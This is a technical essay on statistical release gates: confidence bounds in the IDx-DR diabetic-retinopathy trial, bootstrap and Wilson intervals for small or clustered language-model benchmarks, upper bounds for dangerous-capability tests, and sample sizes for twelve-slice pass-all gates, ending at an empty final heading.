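The 80% figures come from later papers. Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, a group that included FDA staff, write in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (2021) that sensitivity and specificity had to exceed 80% in the population, and that this "corresponded to" study endpoints of 85% and 82.5%. The 2024 paper gives 80% as the FDA's threshold for both measures and subtracts 5 points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity to get the two null values.

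IDx-DR's lower bound for sensitivity cleared 75% and 80% but not 85%. The printed bounds are slightly stricter than the plan required and match the lower ends of two-sided 97.5% intervals, which allow a 1.25% error on each side. The FDA summary's 95% intervals, which allow 2.5% on each side, start at 81.9% and 86.9%. Even a one-sided 95% bound on sensitivity would be only about 83%.

By the exact method, the software had to detect at least 161 of the 198 patients to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and at least 179 to rule out 85%. It detected 173. The trial therefore gives good evidence that sensitivity exceeds 80%, but does not show that it exceeds 85%.

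The successor's trial used the same null values and passed with an observed sensitivity of 79.6% and a lower bound of 75.1%. It would have failed a gate at 80% or 85%. However, some of the trial's published counts are hard to reconcile with the 79.6% sensitivity. The worst-case analysis lists 220 diseased eyes that the software detected, which is 70.7% of the 311 diseased eyes in the main analysis. The main analysis resampled the data to include more severe disease, but the software found 46 of the 60 severe cases (77%), so the resampling cannot explain the higher sensitivity.

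A competing product's trial set its gate more clearly. *Protocol AEYE-DS-001* (2021) uses its performance goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity as the null values, so the exact lower bounds must reach them. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports lower bounds of 83.3% and 88.2% for the first study, which therefore passed. The published percentages imply that the software found 53 of 57 patients with disease. For that count, 83.3% is the Wilson bound, and the exact bound the protocol required is 83.0%, which also passes. IDx-DR would have narrowly missed this gate on both measures, with lower bounds of 81.9% against 82% for sensitivity and 86.9% against 87% for specificity.

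Dvey-Aharon and colleagues tested AEYE-DS with a handheld camera in two further studies. They compare the observed sensitivities of 92% and 93% with the 82% goal, but the lower confidence bounds are 79% and 80%, so neither study would have passed the first study's gate.

### Is 75% too low?

With a null value of 75%, a device that misses a quarter of patients with disease has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test. With 198 patients, a device with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass about 36% of the time.

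Abràmoff and colleagues compare these levels with ordinary care. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. On those figures, a device with sensitivity at the null value would do at least as well as the specialists. Many of the patients it is meant for have no regular eye examinations. Disease also tends to progress slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed.

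Experts can also ask for more than the available tests can deliver. Abramoff and colleagues cite a survey on strep throat tests in which 80% of paediatricians wanted a sensitivity of at least 95%, which none of the tests under consideration could achieve. For the retinal software, according to the 2024 paper, the FDA led a structured process in which clinical experts from around the world agreed on a sensitivity of 80%.

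A null value of 85% would have made the trial far larger. If true sensitivity were the 87.4% that the trial observed, a study would need about 2,200 patients with disease for a 90% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 85%. At the trial's rate of disease, that means about 9,000 analysable patients instead of 819. Choosing a lower null value to keep a trial affordable is acceptable, but the published result should give that value as the threshold.

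### How the hypotheses set the sample size

The trial used a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, so the multiplier for a false pass is 1.96 instead of the 1.645 that goes with 5%. For sensitivity, the planners needed to distinguish 85% from 75%. With 85% power, the sample size formula gives

n = ((1.96√(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.036√(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10)² = 148.5,

which rounds up to the 149 patients with disease in the plan. For specificity, they needed to distinguish 82.5% from 77.5%. With 90% power, the formula gives

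n = ((1.96√(0.775 × 0.225) + 1.282√(0.825 × 0.175)) ÷ 0.05)² = 681.7,

or 682 patients without disease. The paper says only that both calculations aimed for at least 85% power, but these are the values that reproduce its numbers. Specificity needs far more patients mainly because its margin is half as wide.

The trial had 198 patients with disease, more than planned, and 621 without, fewer than planned. Those numbers give a power of about 94% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, close to the 93% and 87% in the paper. This confirms that 85% and 82.5% were the expected sensitivity and specificity in the trial's design.

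The trial succeeded only if it rejected both null hypotheses. Otherwise a program that flagged every patient could have passed on sensitivity alone, despite having zero specificity. Neither test needs a stricter error rate, because a device that is inadequate on one measure can succeed only by passing that measure's test by chance. Requiring both rejections also raises the chance of blocking a good device. A device exactly as good as the planners expected would pass both tests about 0.94 × 0.87 = 82% of the time, so roughly one such trial in five would fail.

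### Enrichment with high-risk patients

Partway through the trial, the practices began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. The protocol specified this step, called enrichment, in advance. A statistician who could not see the software's results or the disease gradings decided when to start it.

Of the 819 analysable patients, 319 came from enrichment, and 101 of those (32%) had disease. Among the other 500, 97 (19%) had it. At the lower rate, the trial would have needed about 1,020 analysable patients to find the same 198 with disease.

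Sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the disease and specificity only among those without it, so the higher rate of disease does not by itself distort either. But the patients added by enrichment may differ in other ways. If their disease is more severe, it is easier to detect, and sensitivity will be higher than in an ordinary clinic. Patients with high blood sugar but without the disease may also more often have minor changes in the retina that trigger false alarms.

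The researchers adjusted specificity for enrichment, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. They did not adjust sensitivity, because enrichment was meant to bring in more severe cases. The 87.2% sensitivity comes from a standard small-sample adjustment, although the FDA summary describes it as corrected for enrichment. The adjustment here adds half a patient to the detected cases and half to the missed ones, giving 173.5 ÷ 199.

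The published counts show that disease severity could not have changed the result much. The software detected 37 of the 38 patients with sight-threatening disease and 136 of the 160 with less severe disease. With only the less severe cases, sensitivity would have been 85.0%, with a lower bound of about 78.5%, which is above 75% but below 80%.

Enrichment has a larger effect on the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. This value was 72.7% in the trial, but it would be about 67% if 19% of patients had the disease and the observed sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

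### Missing gradings and unusable pictures

The main analysis left out the 40 patients without a grading. Leaving patients out can make a device look more accurate than it is if the missing patients are the hard cases, so the researchers also calculated a worst case. They assumed that every ungraded patient the software had cleared was diseased and every one it had flagged was healthy. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity was 89.8%.

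The paper gives a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, and concludes that the device still passes. That interval looks too narrow. A sensitivity of 80.7% corresponds to about 173 detected out of 214, for which the exact lower bound is very close to 75%. The FDA summary gives the same percentages but describes the calculation differently, with 35 ungraded patients who all had disease. That version fits 188 out of 233, which also has a lower bound of about 75%. In the worst case, then, the trial would have been on the borderline of passing.

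The worst case is very unlikely, since it requires the software to be wrong about every ungraded patient. But it also leaves out the 33 patients whose pictures the software could not use, 10 of whom had disease. The AEYE-DS protocol includes a check that counts such patients as errors. Applied to IDx-DR, this check gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, with a lower bound of about 77%, which passes. Combining it with the worst case lowers the sensitivity to about 77% and the bound to about 71%, which fails. An unusable picture is less dangerous than a false all-clear, because under the product's instructions the clinic should retest the patient or refer them to a specialist.

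The missing patients differed systematically from those in the analysis. Of the missing patients, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with 10% of the patients analysed. The analysis was also missing 12.8% of Black participants (34 of 265) and 6.2% of everyone else (39 of 627). The paper reports no significant racial difference between the analysed and missing patients, but directly comparing these two rates gives a p-value of about 0.001.

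### How large a subgroup gap the trial could have missed

Abràmoff and colleagues used a regression to check whether sensitivity varied with age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, lens condition or trial site. They found no significant effect. Specificity was higher in patients over 65 and did not vary significantly with the other features.

The paper does not report how many patients in each racial group had disease, or how many of those the software detected. If disease was equally common in every group, about 56 of the 231 Black patients had it. The table applies the same assumption to other comparisons and shows roughly how far apart two observed sensitivities would have to be for the difference to be significant in a simple test.

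| Comparison | Estimated patients with disease | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 104 and 94 | 9 points |
| Black patients and all others | 56 and 142 | 10 points |
| Hispanic patients and all others | 32 and 166 | 13 points |
| One average site and the other nine | 20 and 178 | 15 points |

Suppose the software had detected 45 of 56 Black patients with disease and 128 of the 142 others. The total would still be 173, but sensitivity would be 80% for Black patients and 90% for everyone else, so Black patients would be twice as likely to get a false all-clear. The difference would not be statistically significant. If those were the true rates, a trial of this size would fail to detect the gap about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 15 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

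A lower bound for each group would have been more informative than the regression, which can miss a real gap simply because a group is small. In this example, the bound for Black patients would be about 67.5%, well below the null value of 75%. But a gate on that bound would have been hard to pass even if the software worked equally well for everyone. With 56 cases, it would need to detect at least 49 to rule out 75%, and with a true sensitivity of 87.4% it would fail about four times in ten. For this group alone to have the power the planners wanted overall, the trial would have needed 149 Black patients with disease, or about 616 analysable Black participants instead of 231.

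Some medical subgroups were even smaller. The cross-sectional scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The software flagged 16 of them, or 84%, but the confidence interval runs from 60% to 97%.

Abràmoff and colleagues also give a reason to expect equal performance across races. IDx-DR has separate detectors for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, and doctors look for the same signs in patients of every race. This makes the software less likely to rely on an irrelevant feature, as the pneumothorax model may have done with chest drains. Performance could still differ if the camera captures those signs less well in some groups, or if cataracts obscure them more often.

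The paper on the successor's trial reports p-values for differences in sensitivity and specificity by sex, race and ethnicity, but again omits the results for each group. None of the six p-values was below 0.05, but three were below 0.10. The paper concludes that there was no racial, ethnic or sex bias, but non-significant tests can't establish that.

### The rules that the FDA attached

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through its De Novo process, which is for devices with no equivalent already on the market. The decision created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device" and set conditions, known as special controls, that also apply to later products of the same type. The regulation, in eCFR's *Title 21*, requires developers to test sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the conditions in which clinics will use the device. They must give a confidence interval for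 each measure and include the intervals in the product's labelling. They must also test how much results vary with the camera and the person using it.

Another condition is that the developer may not treat repeated samples from one patient as statistically independent "without adequate justification". A person's two eyes often have similar disease, so a second eye adds less information than a second patient. If both eyes always gave the same result, counting 400 eyes from 200 people as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

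The main IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by counting each patient once, according to the worse eye. A smaller study of the software's consistency photographed 24 people ten times each and found 99.6% agreement across 235 usable sets of pictures. Because the sets come from so few people, they are weak evidence of how consistent the software would be in a wider population. The trial of the software's successor counted eyes separately, but used a bootstrap that kept each patient's eyes together.

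The special controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and no value that the lower bound must clear. They do not require subgroup results either, although the FDA's special controls for another type of software, also in eCFR, require developers to report performance separately by clinical risk factors such as age and other illnesses.

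## Language-model test scores: computing a bound when the data are few or clustered

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. Many benchmarks are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems, and FrontierMath, with about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. Expert questions are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. Many benchmarks also take several questions from the same passage, template or software project. A second question about the same passage adds less information than an unrelated one, like a patient's second eye in the retinal trials.

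The bootstrap can handle clustered questions and more complicated scores. However, it is unreliable on small tests with scores near 0% or 100%, and release decisions often depend on such scores.

### The bootstrap, step by step

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the technique, and one of the examples was the error rate of a classifier. The bootstrap treats the test sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. With 100 marked answers, the analyst does the following:

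1. Draw 100 answers at random from the 100, putting each one back before the next draw. Some answers will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the score on this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 scores and take the 500th lowest, which is the 5th percentile. This is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

The last step is called the percentile method. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, credits it to a later paper by Efron (1981).

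If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, the percentile bootstrap bound is 85%, compared with 83.6% for the exact method. The bootstrap bound is too high because it uses the spread of scores at 90% accuracy, and scores vary more when true accuracy is lower. A gate that accepts a bound equal to its 85% threshold would release a model with a true accuracy of 85% in 9.9% of tests, about twice the intended rate.

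The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses the same resamples but reads off a different percentile. It needs two numbers. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of resamples that score below the original result, converted to a point on the normal curve. The acceleration a reflects how skewed the data are, and the analyst estimates it by recomputing the score with each answer left out in turn. For a one-sided 95% lower bound, the percentile to read is

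Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.645) ÷ (1 − a(z₀ − 1.645))),

where Φ converts a point on the normal curve back to a probability. If z₀ and a are both zero, this is the usual 5%. With 90 right out of 100, about 42% of resamples score below 90, so z₀ is −0.21, and a is −0.044. The formula then gives 1.3%, and the score at that percentile is 83%. Software that counts half of the tied resamples as "below" gives 84%. Either is close to the exact bound.

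### Perfect scores

If a model gets all 30 questions right, every resample also scores 100%, so the bound is 100% too. Running more resamples does not change this, and neither does using BCa, which takes its bound from the same resampled scores.

| Method | One-sided 95% lower bound for 30 right out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% |
| Wilson | 91.7% |
| Bayesian, with all accuracies equally likely beforehand | 90.8% |
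| Bootstrap with one made-up success and one made-up failure | 90.6% |
| Exact | 90.5% |

A model with a true accuracy of 95% answers all 30 questions correctly in 21% of 30-question tests. A percentile-bootstrap gate with a 95% threshold would release the model every time this happens, although the intended rate of such releases is 5%.

Anglin proposes adding one made-up success and one made-up failure to the data before resampling, so that even a perfect score leaves some variation. In Anglin's simulations, this kept the coverage of 95% intervals at or above 95% for true scores between 50% and 95%, with sample sizes of 10 to 250.

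### Few positives and extreme percentiles

Even a large test can have too few cases for the bootstrap if the measure depends on a rare kind of case. Sensitivity, for example, uses only the positive cases. If a slice has 30 cases and three are positive, about 4% of resamples contain no positives, which leaves sensitivity undefined. AUC has a similar weakness. If the three positives all score higher than every negative, the AUC is 1 in every resample that contains both positives and negatives.

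Anglin tested confidence intervals for the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson and exact formulas do not apply. When 10% of texts were positive and the sample had 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap's 95% intervals rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding one made-up case of each kind (true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative) brought coverage to about 95% in almost every setting.

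The bootstrap also fails for extreme percentiles of the data. Suppose a gate requires 99% of replies to arrive within a time limit, and the developer measures 100 replies. No resample can contain a reply slower than the slowest one observed, but there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all 100 replies are faster than the true 99th percentile. The bootstrap's upper bound is therefore too low in at least 37% of tests, whatever confidence level the developer chooses. The slowest observed reply is a valid 95% upper bound on the 99th percentile only if the developer measures at least 299 replies.

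### Coverage in small evaluations

Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. In 2024 the CLT was the usual basis for error bars on language-model scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended this approach and considered the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score was complicated. For right-or-wrong answers, this approach gives the Wald interval.

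Bowyer and colleagues tested several types of confidence interval on small simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the CLT's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. The percentile bootstrap also fell short. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates it with the results.

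The Bayesian method had an advantage in these simulations because it assumed the same distribution of accuracies that the researchers had used to generate the data. This match guarantees correct coverage on average. When they generated data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the CLT intervals.

A bound with good average coverage can still have a false-pass rate above 5% at a particular threshold. For example, with 30 questions and a threshold of 91.5%, a gate that uses the Wilson bound would pass a model with a true accuracy of 91.5% in 7% of tests.

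Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, extended the comparison to more methods and to real benchmark results. The real-data tests drew small samples from large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark score as the truth. This table gives the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals for right-or-wrong scores:

| Data and method | 15 questions | 30 | 50 | 100 |
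|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, percentile bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Simulated, BCa | 68% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| Simulated, Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Real, percentile bootstrap | 86% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Real, BCa | 83% | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Real, Wilson | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions. These intervals do less badly on real data than in simulations, which include many accuracies close to 0% or 100%. But a model that is ready for release should have high accuracy, so the simulated results may be the better guide for a gate. When accuracy is very high, nearly all the intervals that miss the true accuracy lie above it, which is the kind of error that causes false passes.

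The table also shows that BCa had slightly worse coverage than the percentile method with 15 questions. The claim in *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for running large evaluations, that BCa has better coverage therefore does not always hold.

### Questions that share a passage or template

DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get several of the questions wrong, so their results are correlated. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for this. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each question's score, adds up the differences within each passage and squares each passage's total. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of questions:

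SE = √(Σ (passage total)²) ÷ n.

If the answers within a passage are unrelated, their differences tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they always agree, each passage counts as a single observation.

For a Claude model on DROP, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. For its one-sided 95% lower bound to clear a threshold, the model would have to score 2.2 points above the threshold instead of 0.7. On MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, clustering increased the standard error by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

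The cluster bootstrap also accounts for clustering, by resampling whole passages instead of individual questions. If a test has 20 passages with five questions each, every resample draws 20 passages with replacement and includes all five questions each time a passage is drawn. In a medical trial, the analyst would resample patients and keep all the images from each one.

Both methods need many clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions with different details. A small language model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from.

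| Templates × versions of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Each test had 100 problems, and the ordinary interval stayed about the same width even as the true spread more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap did much better, but its coverage was still too low with 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, its coverage was 53% when Qiu took 40 tasks from two projects. When all 40 came from one project, coverage was 0%, because every resample contained the same project and the interval had no width.

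The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, estimates how much clustering inflates the variance when each cluster has m questions and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clusters. Qiu used separate questions to estimate ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic. With 10 versions per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered tests. For SWE-bench, the published results of 10 other systems were enough to estimate ρ for a typical new one. This approach works with very few clusters because the information about differences between them comes from outside the test.

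Alternatively, an analyst can use the reduced sample size in the Wilson formula. Anglin found that this gave about the right coverage when the size was reduced further to allow for the uncertainty from having few clusters. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, with five questions on each of 20 passages and ρ at 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 56, and the second adjustment reduces it to 50. The Wilson bound falls from 84.0% to 80.9%.

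Bowyer and colleagues also found that on small tests, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that let accuracy vary between clusters did well at every test size. That model again had an advantage, because it matched how they had generated the data.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Qiu grouped the MATH-500 benchmark by subject and difficulty and found a large apparent clustering effect, but the effect disappeared when every simulated test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. If a benchmark always covers the same subjects in the same proportions, treating them as randomly chosen clusters makes the interval too wide. Passages are different because they are usually a sample from many that the benchmark could have used.

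### Comparing two models on the same questions

When a no-regression gate tests the old and new models on the same questions, the analyst can use the paired bootstrap, which resamples questions and keeps both models' answers to each question together. The analyst computes the difference in scores on each resample and takes the 5th percentile of those differences as the lower bound.

Suppose the old model gets 88 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 90. Both are right on 84, only the new model is right on six, and only the old one on four. The gate allows a fall of up to five points. The paired bootstrap bound on the change is −3 points, so the new model passes. If the analyst treated the results as two separate tests, the usual normal formula would give a bound of −5.3 points, and the new model would fail.

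Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra questions. Detecting a small difference still takes a large test. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, even with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Running a model several times on each question reduces the random variation in its answers, but the analyst has to average the runs for each question first, because ten answers to each of 30 questions are not 300 independent results.

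If the questions are also clustered, the analyst can resample whole clusters and keep the pairs intact. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this for a comparison with 154 test items based on 24 source tables, resampling the tables 10,000 times and keeping each table's items together.

Clustering can change which comparisons are conclusive. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. After a correction for clustering by subject, five or six of the nine comparisons were unresolved in nearly every bootstrap resample. This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects, but too strict if the developer cares only about those 14.

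The paired bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width when the data don't vary. If two models agree on all 30 questions, every resampled difference is zero, although the models could still disagree on as many as 9.5% of questions in general. Arawjo found that paired bootstrap intervals for right-or-wrong answers had only 89% coverage with 100 simulated questions, but 95% with 100 real ones. The simulations included extreme cases in which nearly all disagreements favoured one model.

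Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one made-up question that only the first model gets right and one that only the second gets right, then applies a normal-approximation formula. Its lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for paired data. It also produced fewer false findings of a difference (1.2% against 2.3%) but detected slightly fewer real differences (20% against 24%). Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 questions.

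### Dangerous abilities need an upper bound

Some tests measure abilities that a developer does not want a model to have, such as breaking into computer networks. For these tests, the developer should presume that the model has the ability and release it only if the upper confidence bound on its true success rate is below a set limit.

Suppose the limit is 20% and a model completes 3 of 30 tasks. The point estimate is 10%, but the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 24%, so the test has not ruled out a dangerous level of ability. The upper bound comes from the same binomial calculation as the lower one. It is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, where x is the number of tasks completed out of n.

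A gate that blocked models only when the lower bound exceeded the limit would reward developers for testing too little. If a model completed two of five tasks, its observed rate would be 40%, twice the 20% limit, but its lower bound would be 7.6%, so the gate would release it. The upper bound of 81% correctly reflects that five tasks can rule out only very high rates.

The percentile bootstrap is especially misleading here. If the model completes none of the tasks, every resample scores 0%, so the upper bound is 0% even after three tasks. With the exact method, ruling out a success rate of 20% takes at least 14 independent tasks with no successes, and ruling out 10% takes at least 29.

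An upper-bound gate also stops many models that are below the limit. With 30 tasks and a limit of 20%, a model passes only if it completes at most two tasks. A model with a true success rate of 10% would pass only 41% of the time, and raising that chance to 90% would take about 109 tasks. Realistic tests of dangerous abilities can be expensive to build, so the developer may have to choose between a long delay and a judgement based on other evidence.

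A bound is harder to compute when the model gets several attempts at each task. An attacker may need only one success, so a developer might count a task as completed if any of 16 attempts works. For this measure, with 10 templates, Qiu's correction for clustering widened the 95% intervals, but they still covered the true value only 76% of the time. Confidence bounds also don't account for differences between the test tasks and real attacks, or for a model that would do better with different instructions or tools.

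### How Anthropic's 2026 system cards apply a threshold

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model and the risks it found. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a model's ability to automate AI research and development. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concludes that the model does not cross this threshold because it is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in this area but "not close to substituting for" its own research scientists and engineers.

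The first argument ranks two models, and the second is a judgement about what a model could do at work. Neither compares a score, or a confidence bound on one, with a numerical limit. Consistently lower results are good evidence for a ranking, because a model of equal ability would do worse on all of five independent evaluations only about 3% of the time. But evaluations of related skills are not independent. Also, the ranking can show that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold only if Mythos 5 is known to be below it, so any uncertainty about Mythos 5 also applies to Sonnet 5.

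Confidence bounds could strengthen the ranking, but they could not show whether a model can replace researchers unless Anthropic also specified which tasks the model would have to complete and how often.

Uncertainty did affect a different judgement in September, when Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An upper confidence bound also rises when the evidence is weaker, but the card gives the change in words, not as a calculated bound.

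## Twelve slices that must all pass: a worked gate and its price

A pass-all rule releases a system only if every listed slice passes. Suppose a program looks for a disease on medical scans. The developer splits the test patients by four ethnic groups and three age bands, making twelve slices that don't overlap. In each slice, the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity must exceed 80%. The program's true sensitivity is 90% in every slice, so it should pass. But if each slice has 82 patients with the disease, the gate blocks the program more than nine times in ten.

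### Why the twelve tests need no correction

Statisticians who run several tests usually make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false finding. A pass-all gate does not need this, for the same reason that the IDx-DR trial did not need it for its two measures. A false pass happens when the gate releases a system with at least one slice at or below 80%. Call that slice j. The gate cannot release the system unless slice j passes, so

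P(all twelve pass) ≤ P(slice j passes) ≤ 5%.

The 5% is the error rate of slice j's own test. The argument holds no matter how many slices are bad or how strongly their results are correlated.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this as a general theorem (journal version 1982). The method is called an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is a union, that at least one slice is too weak, and the gate rejects it only if all twelve slices pass, which is the intersection. Berger's example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties including strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, apply the same logic to generic drugs, where the amount reaching the blood must be neither too far below the original drug's nor too far above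 it.

Berger also showed that the 5% limit for each slice can't be loosened without raising the gate's worst-case false-pass rate above 5%. If one slice is exactly at the threshold and the others are so good that they always pass, the gate releases the system as often as that one slice passes its test. Testing each slice at 6% would therefore raise the worst-case rate to 6%. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, among rules where better results never turn a pass into a block, none with the same false-pass limit blocks fewer good systems.

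Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, object that requiring every test to pass can be far stricter than intended. If a drug does nothing for either of two independent outcomes, it passes both tests at the 2.5% level only 0.06% of the time. They note that testing each outcome at 15.8% would raise the joint rate to 2.5% and give much more power, although the right adjustment depends on how the tests are correlated.

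With twelve slices, the same adjustment would test each one at a significance level of about 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 5%. A slice could then pass with an observed sensitivity a few points below 80%. A system with eleven excellent slices and one at the threshold would pass 78% of the time. The adjustment controls errors for systems that are mediocre everywhere, but separate tests are meant to catch a system that fails in one slice. The FDA's drug trial guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), rejects raising the significance level even from 5% to 6% or 7% when a drug must succeed on every main outcome.

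### The price in patients

The limit on false passes costs nothing extra, but false blocks multiply. By the normal approximation, a single slice has 80% power with

n = ((1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1)² = 82.9,

or 83 positives (patients with the disease). The chance that twelve independent slices all pass is then 0.8¹², or 7%.

The FDA guidance does the same calculation for two outcomes, where power falls from 80% to 64%, and suggests aiming for about 90% power on each. It advises caution about requiring more than two. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* adds that the larger samples may be impossible to collect for rare diseases.

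For an 80% chance that all twelve slices pass, each slice needs a power of 0.8^(1/12), or 98.2%. This raises the multiplier 0.842 to 2.088, and the formula gives 165 positives per slice. If the developer also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by twelve, the multiplier 1.645 would rise to 2.638 and the requirement to 283 positives per slice.

Exact binomial calculations change these numbers somewhat. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) gives the designs with 82 and 112 positives in the table below, and *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* gives the one with 135. The other two rows extend the same method.

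| Positives per slice | Detections needed | One slice passes | All twelve pass | Total patients if 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 81% | 7% | 9,840 |
| 112 | 97 | 91% | 31% | 13,440 |
| 135 | 116 | 95% | 55% | 16,200 |
| 176 | 150 | 98% | 82% | 21,120 |
| 284, with Bonferroni | 245 | 98% | 81% | 34,080 |

With the 165 positives calculated from the normal approximation, all twelve slices pass only 75% of the time, so the developer should plan for 176. The Bonferroni correction is unneeded and adds about 13,000 patients.

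The patient totals are averages, and a slice of 1,760 patients will have fewer than 176 positives about half the time, so the developer should keep recruiting until each slice reaches its quota of positives. Adding a gate on specificity would require few extra patients, because each slice would also contain nearly 1,600 people without the disease.

These calculations treat the slices as independent, which is reasonable even though one program reads every scan, because each slice contains different patients. The developer could instead define twelve overlapping slices: two sexes, three age bands, three makes of scanner and four ethnic groups. Each patient would then count in four slices. If the groups within each feature were equally large, about 7,040 patients would give every slice at least 176 positives. Overlap tends to make slices pass or fail together, which raises the chance that a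 good system passes them all. Even under the least favourable correlation, about 169 positives per slice would be enough by the normal approximation, compared with 165 for independent slices.

The overlapping list needs less data because it is a weaker test. It would miss poor performance on older patients in one ethnic group if the model performed well on younger patients in that group and on older patients in other groups.

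Existing clinical datasets are often too small for such combinations. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines patient groups in which equally good models disagree. It had adequate statistical power for 75% of groups defined by one feature, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, had 78 groups, with a median of 308 patients and a minimum of 30. In its simulations, detecting a five-point gap in sensitivity with 80% probability required 8,000 to 12,000 patients per group.

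### Claims that do need a correction

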